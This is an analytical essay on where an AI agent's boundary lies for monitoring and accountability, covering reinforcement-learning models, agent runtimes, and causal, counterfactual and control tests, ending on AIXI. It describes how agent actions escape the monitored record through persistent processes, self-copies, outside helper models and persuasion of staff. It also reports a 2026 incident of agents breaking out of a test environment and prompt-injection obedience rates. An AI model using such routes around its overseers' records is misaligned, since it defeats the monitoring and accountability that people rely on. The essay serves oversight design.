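# Where an AI agent ends: drawing its boundary for monitoring and accountability

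## What an agent is in the standard model, and why its edge matters

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes. In 2026 the term mostly means software built around a large language model that can search the web, write and run programs, send messages and change files on someone's behalf. The person or organisation it acts for is called its principal.

A company that runs an AI agent has to decide what to record and review. After harm occurs, a court, a regulator or the company has to decide whose act caused it. Both decisions require a boundary between the agent and everything else. The usual way of drawing that boundary predates language models and comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

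### Agent and environment

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the standard model with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. At each step, the robot's decision-making program receives one observation, whether the battery is high or low, and picks an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, if the battery is low, go home to recharge. The world responds with a new battery reading and a reward, one point for each can and minus three whenever the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot.

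The program is the agent, and everything else is the environment, including the robot's own arm, gripper and battery. The function p(s′, r | s, a) describes how the environment behaves. It gives the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. For instance, if the robot searches when its battery is high, the battery stays high with probability α and drops to low with probability 1 − α. These probabilities depend on the state and the action, but not on how the program chose the action.

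A model like this, in which agent and environment are separate and interact only through fixed channels for actions and observations, is called Cartesian, after Descartes's division of mind from body. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, think it can describe seemingly any learning or control problem. However, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts this picture with that of an embedded agent, which is made of the same stuff as its environment and can change itself or encounter copies of itself there.

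The modeller chooses where the edge goes, within limits. Sutton and Barto's rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it, so the edge marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. But they also allow the edge to sit in different places for different purposes. In one exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions are the turns of the steering wheel, the forces on the tyres, the twitches of muscle, or the choice of where to drive. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) points out that even in a toy learning program, it may be unclear which lines are the agent and which the environment if the programmer wrote it as one long series of instructions. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, adds that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control grows.

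In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly all agents admit many plausible boundaries, and that the choice of boundary can change important conclusions, such as which policy counts as optimal. For a learner that runs on a neural network, the boundary might include the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. They describe their argument as philosophical and leave open how to choose a frame. This matters less to an overseer, who already has a purpose and can ask which boundary serves it.

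### What a present-day agent consists of

A language model on its own turns text into text. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, normally stay the same while people use it. Developers turn the model into an agent by surrounding it with software called a runtime. In rough outline, the runtime builds a prompt from the user's goal, a description of the available tools and whatever has happened so far. The model replies with reasoning and a request for an action, such as a web search or a command. The runtime parses the request, checks it against the agent's permissions, executes it and adds the result to the model's next input. These steps repeat in a loop until a stopping condition is met. A run is one execution of this loop on one task, with its own context, budget and record.

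*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the boundary between the learned model and the engineered runtime the Cartesian cut. The two sides exchange only symbols in a format the runtime can parse: text, structured data and function calls. The runtime determines much of what people would call the agent's behaviour, including which tools exist, what the agent may access, when it stops, how it retries after an error and what it keeps in memory. The model can access only the settings that the runtime writes into the prompt. Changing these settings can make the same model dependable or erratic.

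Writers draw the agent's edge in two places. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, the agent is the model alone, since it cannot change its permissions at will, and the runtime is the nearest layer of its environment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, draws the edge further out, so that the agent includes the model, the software that runs the loop, and the software that gives it tools and memory. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) likewise defines agents as compound software systems containing one or more models. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, has the longest list, with eight components, the last of which is logging and monitoring. That makes the agent's record part of the agent, which suits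 engineers well enough but is awkward for anyone who later wants to use the record as independent evidence.

The parts of an agent also aren't always firmly separated. In many OpenClaw-style agents (OpenClaw is an open-source agent runtime), the model, tool execution, memory and file access all operate in a single trust domain, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). A diagram can therefore show boundaries that don't exist in the running software.

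### Why overseers watch the interface

The Cartesian model appeals to overseers because it limits what they have to monitor. If all of the agent's influence on the world passes through the action channel, then a complete record of that channel covers all of that influence, and overseers don't have to work out what happens among billions of weights.

The cut is a convenient place to keep such a record because everything that crosses it is already machine-readable. Developers can log each request there, withhold tools, cap the rate of actions or confine code to a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running it. The monitored interface is the set of actions, messages and reasoning that an overseer records and can review. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) goes further and argues that enforcement is possible only at the line between a model's decision and its effect, since instructions in a prompt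 do not reliably constrain the model. It reports that agents running on GPT-4 in tests obeyed an attacker's instructions about 24% of the time when these were planted in text the agents read. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the rate is weak evidence about current models, but the argument does not depend on it. The paper also finds support in an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents went from a test environment into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, limited only by the enforceable boundary and not by the intended one.

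The EU AI Act builds on the same idea. Its *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events "over the lifetime of the system", from December 2027 for some categories and August 2028 for others. This requirement assumes that someone has decided what the system is and when its lifetime ends.

The standard model has known weaknesses even before an agent extends itself. The reasoning a model writes out before acting may be plausible but have little connection to the computation that produced the action. The cut between model and runtime is also weakening, because developers increasingly train models on the results of long sequences of tool use. Models then learn in their weights how to choose tools, when to stop and how to recover from errors, which used to be set by explicit rules in the runtime. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this shift will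 continue and that overseers will lose leverage as it does.

A deeper difficulty is that a complete record of actions gives a complete account of influence only if the overseer also knows how the environment responds. This is easy for the can-collecting robot, because the current state, the actions and the function p together give the probability of everything that follows. But the state has to include every aspect of the past that affects the future. Two battery levels are enough for the robot, while for an agent that writes programs and letters, the state includes each program and letter and whoever has read them.

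### Five kinds of extension

An extension is anything outside the original agent that carries on its work. Suppose a furniture maker has an agent update its list of timber suppliers. The run takes an hour on a Monday morning, and the overseer records every tool call and message and all the reasoning.

- **Code.** The agent adds a formula to the shared ordering sheet that picks the cheapest supplier. The record shows the formula going in. It does not show the order that goes out in March, when a supplier mistypes a price and the formula selects it.
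- **A process.** The agent starts a program that checks prices every night. The run is over by ten o'clock and the program is not, and nothing it does from then on appears in the run's record.
- **A helper model.** The agent sends the supply contracts to a model at another firm and asks for a summary. The record has the request and the reply. In between, the helper wrote to two of the suppliers with queries, and any trace of that is with the other firm.
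- **A file.** The agent leaves a note for later runs that one supplier, Northwood, delivers late. A week on, a new run reads the note and drops Northwood. It is a successor, a later run that takes over unfinished work. Monday's record contains a note and no decision, and the next one contains a decision whose grounds lie in a different record.
- **A person.** The agent emails the purchasing clerk a well-argued case for paying one supplier in advance. She pays, with her own password, through a system that the overseer of the agent has never looked at.

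As a defender of the Cartesian model can rightly point out, the agent acted only through its action channel, the record captured the action, and the environment produced what followed. But this does not help the overseer much. An ordinary side effect, such as a full disk, ends once it has happened or at least stays the same, whereas the nightly program keeps choosing what to do in response to what it finds, which was the agent's job. Its choices depend on prices that did not exist on Monday, so even a careful reader of Monday's record could not learn what they will be.

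The obvious remedy is to record the extensions as well. This is feasible for code, processes and files on the company's own machines, though it takes storage and attention. The helper model is harder to record. Reid and colleagues point out that a company can oversee a whole system of agents only while it governs all of them, which it no longer does once other organisations' agents take part. The problem is also harder to see because the terms "tool", "user" and "agent" overlap. IMDA notes that a supervising agent may call a specialist agent as a tool, and for Feng and colleagues an agent's user may itself be an AI. The same software can therefore appear as a tool in one company's diagram and as an agent in another's.

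The clerk is the hardest to deal with. Some developers keep a system safe by letting it advise but not act. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* identifies the main weakness of that design, which is that the system can still exert control through its recommendations. Recording that influence would mean watching the clerk, and then perhaps the colleagues she talks to. The overseer has to stop somewhere and needs a test for where. That test might look at causes, at whose policy would have differed, or at what the agent can still steer.

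### Monitoring and accountability

Monitoring involves deciding what to watch before any harm occurs, while accountability involves working out whose act it was afterwards. The two are easy to confuse because both use logs, and IMDA lists both as purposes of a single logging component.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, distinguish monitoring from accountability. They argue that a log can be evidence, but accountability also needs a forum, meaning somebody who can question the actor, judge the answer and require a correction. The records needed also depend on the person. A developer wants the full trajectory with its errors, while an outsider whose booking the agent cancelled may need only that one action, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. Shi and DiFranzo looked for these elements in 63 public papers and documents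 about agent systems. Forty clearly described how the agent's access to tools works, and 37 described monitoring traces. Six made clear where in the work a checkpoint sits, and one made clear how anybody could contest the result. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and a control that is missing from a public document may still exist in the product. Even so, it is fair to say that builders publish far more about monitoring agents than about accountability for what agents do.

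Typical logs fit that picture. They record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this is too little for high-risk work, where many serious failures come from confusion over who had delegated what and who was supposed to be checking.

A company can also be held accountable without a precise boundary around its software. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking. According to IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including the chatbot. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the website, for which the airline was responsible. Nobody had to establish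 where the chatbot ended and the rest of the site began. The small-claims decision applies only to the parties, but it shows that identifying the responsible company can settle liability when the program's boundary cannot.

Responsibility for an agent can shift without any change to its software. On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act under which the builders of agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability for an agent's hacking. Around the same time, one of the largest providers updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's commentary *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Neither the bill nor the terms change what an agent can reach or what an overseer should monitor.

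This is why one boundary may not serve both monitoring and accountability. The furniture maker has good reason to watch what its agent sends the clerk, and perhaps to hold large payments that result. That does not make her payment the agent's act. She had a choice about whether to pay, and making it was her job. If she is treated as part of the agent, nobody asks her why she paid. A company can also remain responsible for something it no longer monitors. After the nightly program has run for some months without trouble, the overseer may sensibly stop checking it, because attention is limited and other things are riskier. But if the program places a ruinous order in its second year, the company cannot excuse itself by saying it had stopped checking. If responsibility ended where the record ends, a principal could reduce what it answers for by recording less.

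There are still good reasons to tie monitoring to accountability, but they are weaker reasons to draw the same boundary for both. A principal that must answer for whatever its agent starts has a motive to watch it, and with separate boundaries a company can be liable for things it had no means of seeing. The two could be tied together by, for example, requiring whoever deploys an agent to keep a list of what it starts. But the furniture maker may well owe a supplier something for what the helper model wrote and still have no way to read the other firm's letters.

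## Three tests for whether something belongs to an agent

Suppose the furniture maker's agent has decided to drop Northwood, the supplier that delivers late, and needs to send it a message cancelling the next order. The agent can run a script that sends the message, ask the helper model at the other firm to pass it on, or ask the purchasing clerk. The script sends the message every time the agent runs it and never otherwise. The helper passes the message on nine times in ten when asked. When not asked, it still cancels the order one time in ten, because it has read the contracts and the delivery notes. The clerk cancels six times in ten when asked and three times in ten when not asked, because she has her own doubts about Northwood.

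The script, the helper and the clerk are invented, but they are enough to show the difference between three tests for whether something belongs to an agent. A causal test depends on whether changing the agent's action would have changed the thing or the outcome. A counterfactual test depends on whether it is the thing or its maker that would have had a different policy (rule for choosing actions) if the thing's effects had been different. A control test depends on whether the agent can still steer, stop or redirect the thing. Researchers developed most of the mathematics behind these tests for other purposes, such as explaining past events or getting robots to explore, and it does not always fit this one well.

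### The causal test

Write X for what the thing does, or for an outcome such as the cancellation reaching Northwood, and a and a′ for two actions open to the agent. X passes the causal test if, for some such pair,

P(X | do(a)) ≠ P(X | do(a′))

In words, making the agent do one thing rather than another changes the probability of X.

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives its value from the values of its causes and some random noise. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard definition of an intervention, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the intervention do(Y = y), the modeller replaces the equation that normally determines Y with the constant y and leaves every other equation unchanged.

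This is different from looking up what usually happened after the agent did a. Say the clerk is in the office on half of all days. On those days she cancels nine times in ten after a request and six times in ten without one. On the other days she cancels three times in ten after a request and never without one. The averages are the 0.6 and 0.3 given above. Now suppose the agent asks every day she is in and never when she is out. The log will show a cancellation after 90% of requests and none on days without a request, which looks like an effect of 0.9, though the real effect is 0.3. An overseer can find the real effect only by making the agent ask, or not ask, regardless of where she is, or by knowing enough about her to correct for whether she was in.

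On these figures, the agent's request has an effect of 1.0 through the script, 0.8 through the helper and 0.3 through the clerk. If any effect above zero is enough, all three belong to the agent.

### Causes of a particular event

An effect of 0.3 describes the agent's requests in general, but after harm, people want to know whether a request caused a particular cancellation. If a request never stops the clerk from cancelling when she otherwise would have, then 30 of the 60 cancellations that follow every 100 requests would have happened anyway, and the request made the difference in the other half. For the helper, it made the difference in 80 out of 90 cases.

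The usual way to settle a single case is the but-for test, under which an action causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) describe an awkward result of this test in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*. When a robot arm close to an object moves away from it, the movement counts as a cause of the object's position, because a different movement would have knocked the object somewhere else. By the same reasoning, an agent with access to all of a company's files is a cause of the present state of every file it could have changed but didn't.

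The but-for test can also miss causes. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* uses an example from the philosophical literature in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so by the but-for test her throw was not a cause.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, propose a definition of actual causation, meaning causation of an event that really happened, which gets this right. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

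- Both X = x and the outcome occurred.
- There is a contingency, some setting of variables off the path from X to the outcome, under which changing X would have prevented the outcome. With X left as it was, the outcome must still occur under that contingency, even if one puts any of the variables on the path back to their actual values.
- X = x contains nothing superfluous. Suzy's throwing and sneezing is not a cause, because her throwing is enough.

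For Suzy's throw, the contingency is that Billy doesn't throw, and then whether the bottle breaks depends on whether she throws. For Billy's throw, the matching contingency is that Suzy doesn't throw. But his rock didn't actually hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle stays whole even though he threw, so his throw fails the second condition.

The result depends on the model having separate variables for whose rock hit. In a cruder model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Billy's throw is also a cause. Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal claim holds only relative to a model, and that two closely related models can give different answers. An overseer usually builds the model from the log. If the log shows that two agents wrote to Northwood but not whose message arrived first, the overseer has a model of the cruder kind, and both agents count as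 causes.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern extend the definition from a yes or no to a number. Let k be the smallest number of other variables one has to change before the outcome depends on X alone. The degree of responsibility of X for the outcome is then

1/(k + 1)

and it is 0 if X is not a cause at all.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the result is 11–0, changing one vote would not change the winner. Five other voters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before a given voter became critical, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each voter in the majority is already critical, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In a 1,001–0 vote, each voter's degree is 1/501.

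These numbers don't have to add up to 1, so they are not shares of a whole. The eleven voters' sixths add up to 11/6, and the numbers for the six majority voters in the close election add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) remarks that the degree of responsibility doesn't act like a probability at all, although it also lies between 0 and 1. The degree of responsibility is therefore not enough to decide how to divide a bill among many contributors, such as the 700 or so agents that joined the Hugging Face attack.

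The degree of responsibility is more useful in the clerk's case. Suppose she had already decided to cancel when the agent asked, and the request alone would also have been enough. The request becomes critical after one change, removing her own reasons, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. If she would have done nothing without the request, the degree is 1.

Sometimes nobody knows which of these was the case, especially beforehand. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility averaged over the situations that the actor thought possible before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who, the one with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. An agent that knew the clerk's figures would expect its request to be decisive three times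 in ten, to be one of two sufficient reasons another three times in ten, and to contribute nothing otherwise. Its degree of blame for the cancellation is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × ½, or 0.45.

Whose beliefs go into that average is a legal question. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose patient dies from a side effect the doctor had not heard of. His blame is zero given what he knew, but it may be high given what he should have known. With an AI agent, one must also choose between what the run had in its context and what the principal knew or should have found out. The definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, so neither number measures moral responsibility.

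The causal test's main fault is still that it includes everything downstream. Suppose a haulier responds to the clerk's cancellation in the same proportions as the clerk responds to the agent, 0.6 with it and 0.3 without. The agent's request then has an effect of 0.09 on the haulier and 0.027 on the next person along. The effect keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and through a chain of scripts it doesn't shrink at all. Degree of responsibility doesn't solve this, because it falls when other causes would have been enough, not when the outcome is remote. If every link in a long chain was necessary, the request that started it still has a degree of 1 for the final outcome. An overseer can set a threshold, but the causal test gives no reason to choose one threshold over another.

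### The counterfactual test

Kenton and colleagues wanted a way to recognise agents without assuming in advance which systems are agents. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. So the firm is an agent and the rock isn't.

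Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left 30%. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, these percentages swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left.

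To represent this, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which describes how the ordinary one gets its value. The mechanism is the slipperiness of the ice for the mouse's position, the location of the cheese for its reward, and its decision rule for its choice. An ordinary causal graph has an arrow from the choice to the position and another from the position to the reward. The new graph adds arrows between mechanisms, including one from the location of the cheese to the decision rule, because the mouse changes its rule when the location changes.

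Finding the agents is then a matter of experiment:

1. The experimenter holds everything fixed except two variables, changes one and sees whether the other responds. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow between them. Repeating this for every pair gives the graph.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, the experimenter checks whether the response survives when the variable at its tail no longer affects anything else. The mouse still cares where the cheese is, so the reward passes. It stops caring about the ice once its position has no bearing on the cheese, so position is only a means.
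3. The experimenter also checks whether the response disappears when the variable at the arrow's head no longer affects anything. It does for the mouse, which has no reason to adapt a choice that makes no difference.
4. Where an arrow passes both checks, the variable at its head is a decision and the one at its tail is what the decision is for, its utility. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

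Kenton and colleagues prove that this method recovers the correct structure under five assumptions. Two of them are that every agent responds optimally to every change, and that the experimenter can set every mechanism at will, in a way the agents can learn about. These conditions are realistic in a simulator but hardly ever in an office, where the method is more useful as a thought experiment.

*Discovering Agents* uses its definition to find agents, and does not use it to decide whether something is part of one. Its use for membership is an extension made here. Let m stand for the way the thing's behaviour affects the world and m′ for some other way. Write π_A for the policy of the agent that made or asked the thing, and π_T for the thing's own policy. The thing belongs to the agent if

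π_A(m) ≠ π_A(m′) while π_T(m) = π_T(m′)

with the other policy held fixed in each comparison. In words, the agent would have acted differently if the thing had different effects, and the thing itself would not.

Kenton and colleagues' analysis of a thermostat gives some support for this. If the heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would behave as before, so by the paper's definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

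Now suppose Northwood has changed its order forms, and the same message would double the order instead of cancelling it. If the agent knew this, it would not run the script. The script would send the message regardless, so the script belongs to the agent. If the clerk knew, she would refuse and probably pick up the phone, which makes her a separate agent. This test doesn't depend on the delivery probabilities, so a clerk who had carried out every previous request would still count as a separate agent if she would refuse this one.

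The agent's policy may also depend on how the clerk responds to it. For example, it might write a longer email if it expected her to resist. This doesn't make her part of the agent, but it does indicate that the agent is trying to influence her, and Kenton and colleagues propose using their definition to test for this. They apply it to a system that recommends content by predicting clicks from a model of each user. Earlier researchers had judged that this design gave the system no incentive to change users' opinions. But if the user model is built from past click data, as is common, the system's policy depends on how users' opinions shift in response to its recommendations. An overseer therefore has good reason to read the clerk's email if the agent's policy depends on her responses.

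The helper model is harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy is in general not an agent, because it is frozen after training, but that the training process is one. A language model's weights are frozen too, yet if someone states in the prompt that the message will double the order, the model may not send it. The helper is an agent in its own right if the modeller counts this as a change of policy, but it is like the script if the modeller treats the prompt as one more observation fed to the same frozen policy. The furniture maker's own agent is also a language model with frozen weights, so an argument that rules out the helper on these grounds rules out that agent too, and only the developers who trained the models would count as agents.

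The method proposed by Kenton and colleagues has a known failure with helpers. They try it on an assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences and learns them by watching what the human does. The robot and the human share one utility, and the method assigns all of their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect and hope to repair it in later work. The method would also merge a helper with the agent that made it if the helper had adopted that agent's objective, which may be acceptable. But it would do the same with a clerk who wanted exactly what the agent wanted, which is plainly wrong.

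The main fault of the counterfactual test is that its answer depends on which variables the model includes. For example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, somebody builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. When the model includes all three variables, Kenton and colleagues find that the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are its purpose. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model omits the blueprint, or the purpose if it omits the readings instead. The researchers consider each choice of variables reasonable for somebody.

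This matters for logs because the starting point determines whether the record includes the agent's decision to write the script. If the record starts the next morning, its earliest variable is the script's output. That output looks like a decision, since the agent would have written a different script if its effects had been different, but the agent is missing from the record. A vendor and a customer in dispute over the cancelled order would each have a motive to start the record at a different point. Abel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the boundary in reinforcement learning. A similar remedy applies here, which is to agree on the variables before anyone knows who will benefit from the choice.

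### The control test

The strictest form of the control test is Sutton and Barto's rule, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, that an agent ends where its absolute control ends. Understanding something does not make it part of the agent, just as a person can understand a Rubik's cube completely and still be unable to solve it. Even the reward calculation is outside the agent, although it may happen inside the same robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it. *Reinforcement Learning* adds that an agent in this sense is not like a whole animal or robot, which would contain many agents and other parts.

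Absolute control is all or nothing. A graded version needs some measure of how much control there is, and reinforcement learning has one in empowerment. Its definition is

C = max over p(a) of I(A; X | s)

Here A is the agent's action, X is what happens afterwards, and s is the situation when the agent acts. I(A; X | s) is the mutual information between A and X in that situation, which is the average number of bits one learns about X from knowing A. The maximum is over all probability distributions of the agent's actions. This maximum is Claude Shannon's channel capacity, applied to the link between an agent and its surroundings.

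*Empowerment* (2013) stresses that this measures potential influence. The mix of actions that gives the maximum is not the one the agent follows. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise treats that mix as a way to score a situation, not a forecast of behaviour. Measuring potential influence suits accountability well, because an agent that could have stopped a script and did not was still in control of it.

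In most of this work, X is what the agent itself later senses. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) states explicitly that influence the agent cannot observe therefore does not count. This is reasonable for a robot learning to explore, but it would be a bad rule for an overseer, since an agent that never checked whether Northwood got the message would count as having no control over whether it arrived. For deciding whether something belongs to an agent, X should be what that thing does, whether or not the agent finds out. Seitzer and colleagues similarly measure influence on one chosen entity at a time, such as an object on a table.

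The agent has two possible actions (ask or don't ask), and there are two possible results (delivered or not). The script's capacity is 1 bit, because the result shows exactly what the agent did. The helper errs one time in ten whether or not the agent asks, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so its capacity is about 0.53 bits. The clerk's is about 0.07 bits, so it would take about fifteen requests to get one reliable bit through the clerk. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* points out that capacity strictly describes long-run repeated use, so for a single request the figure is only a rough guide.

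The clerk looks much less controllable under this test than under the causal test, which gave 0.3. For a link as noisy as hers, capacity is roughly proportional to the square of the difference in probabilities, so halving the difference cuts the capacity to about a quarter. Capacity also doesn't depend on direction. A clerk who always did the opposite of what the agent asked would be a 1-bit channel, and an agent that knew this could steer her perfectly. Sutton and Barto's absolute control corresponds to the full 1 bit, which only the script reaches.

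Suppose the agent starts the script at noon, the message is set to go out at midnight, and there is no command to stop it. The agent can then wait, write a second script or change its mind about Northwood, but the message will still go out. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that capacity is zero when every action leads to the same next state, so the script's capacity falls from 1 bit to 0. The helper and the clerk can still read a second message. By one o'clock, the agent may find it easier to redirect the clerk than the script, even though it had the least control over the clerk at noon.

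| | Causal effect of asking | Would its own policy adapt? | Capacity at the moment of asking | Capacity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 1.0 | No | 1 bit | 0, with no stop command |
| Helper model | 0.8 | Depends on the description | about 0.53 bits | Above 0 while a second message can change what it does |
| Clerk | 0.3 | Yes | about 0.07 bits | Above 0 until she acts or stops listening |

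An agent can lose control even if its script has a stop command. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) counts only the sequences of actions that the agent's initial budget allows. If the result is close to zero and comparison runs confirm that this is not an artefact, the paper concludes that there is no real action channel. An agent that has used up its tool calls is in that position.

All of this is harder to measure outside an invented example. Seitzer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how objects move and estimated influence from its predictions. On a simulated robot arm that picks things up and puts them down, their measure had an average precision of 0.96 in detecting when the arm could affect the object, compared with 0.77 for a method based on contact. But the network learned from a large number of recorded movements, and nobody will have that many records of one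 clerk. In addition, according to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the formula for a single agent does not extend directly to several that interact, as the furniture maker's agent and the helper do if each is trying to steer the other.

The control test's main fault is that an agent can avoid accountability by giving up control. If an agent starts a script that it cannot stop, the script is outside the agent's boundary from that moment, and the agent is not accountable for any damage the script does later. An agent that included a stop command would still be accountable for the same damage, so using the test for accountability would reward the more dangerous design.

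We can fix this by measuring control at the last moment the agent had any, which counts the script as part of the agent again, with a full 1 bit of control. But if that script starts a second, and the second starts a third, the agent had the same 1 bit of control over all of them at noon, so the revised test again includes everything downstream. The original test is more useful for monitoring. An overseer who discovers the script at 11 p.m. needs to know that telling the agent to stop it won't work, and that someone has to switch off the machine it runs on.

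## AIXI and Cartesian frames: how formal models draw the edge

The three tests start with an agent someone has already picked out, such as the furniture maker's run, and then place other things inside or outside it. A formal theory of agents has to specify that first agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a gold standard for general intelligence. Its definition fixes the agent's edge, so one can see exactly what goes wrong when an agent reaches across it. Cartesian frames, a theory Garrabrant introduced in 2020, lets the edge move and relates one position to another.

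### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. The history h is the list of all actions and percepts so far. An environment ν is a rule that turns a history and a new action into probabilities for the next percept.

AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. It considers every environment that a computer program can produce and gives each one a starting weight of

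w(ν) = 2^−K(ν)

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more, but every environment on the list has some weight.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write the prediction for the next percept as a weighted average over all these environments:

ξ(eₜ | h, aₜ) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(eₜ | h, aₜ)

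When the percept arrives, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by ν(eₜ | h, aₜ) / ξ(eₜ | h, aₜ). An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the average, ξ, and drops out if it gave the percept zero probability.

To act, AIXI looks ahead to some last step m and picks

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ)

Here Σ(eₜ) is a sum over the possible percepts at step t. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that at every later step it will also pick the best action given what it has seen by then.

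For example, suppose only two environments are left, and the program for one is two bits shorter than the program for the other, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Each day the agent buys timber from its usual yard, which earns 1 point in either environment, or from a new yard, which earns nothing in the more likely environment and 4 points in the other. With one day left, the usual yard is better, because it earns 1 point and the new yard's expected score is 0.8. With two days left, the agent should try the new yard first, because one visit reveals which environment it is in. The expected total is then 0.8 × (0 + 1) + 0.2 × (4 + 4), or 2.4, compared with 2 for using the usual yard twice. AIXI therefore explores when there is time to use what it learns, without a separate rule for exploring.

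Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, because no computer can evaluate every program. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, the agent is made of a more powerful sort of stuff than its environment.

### The rule that nothing can overwrite

Like the function p for the can-collecting robot, ν depends on the agent's actions but not on the policy that produced them, and this draws the edge between agent and environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI's actions adapt to what it perceives, but its policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it.

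AIXI's mathematics can represent an interaction that ends early, because the percepts can stop, but it can't represent a fault or an intruder that changes the agent's rule and leaves it running. When AIXI plans a month ahead, it assumes that it will still be maximising the same sum of rewards on the last day.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only on the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her actions are part of that environment, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare the action she takes with actions she doesn't take.

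Suppose the furniture maker's agent is an AIXI, and it uses one of its actions to start a copy of itself on a second machine. The copy watches different suppliers and places its own orders, which the original learns about from delivery notes. By AIXI's definition, starting the copy is an action, but everything the copy does afterwards is part of the environment, ν, and the original receives the news of its orders as observations.

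The first problem is with AIXI's predictions. The copy receives prices that the original doesn't, so a program that simulates this environment would have to compute what AIXI does with a different history. No program can do that, so the true environment is missing from AIXI's list. Meulemans and colleagues explain that the theorem that such a mixture converges to the truth requires the mixture to give the true environment some weight, a condition known as the grain of truth. Without it, AIXI isn't guaranteed to ever learn to predict its copy.

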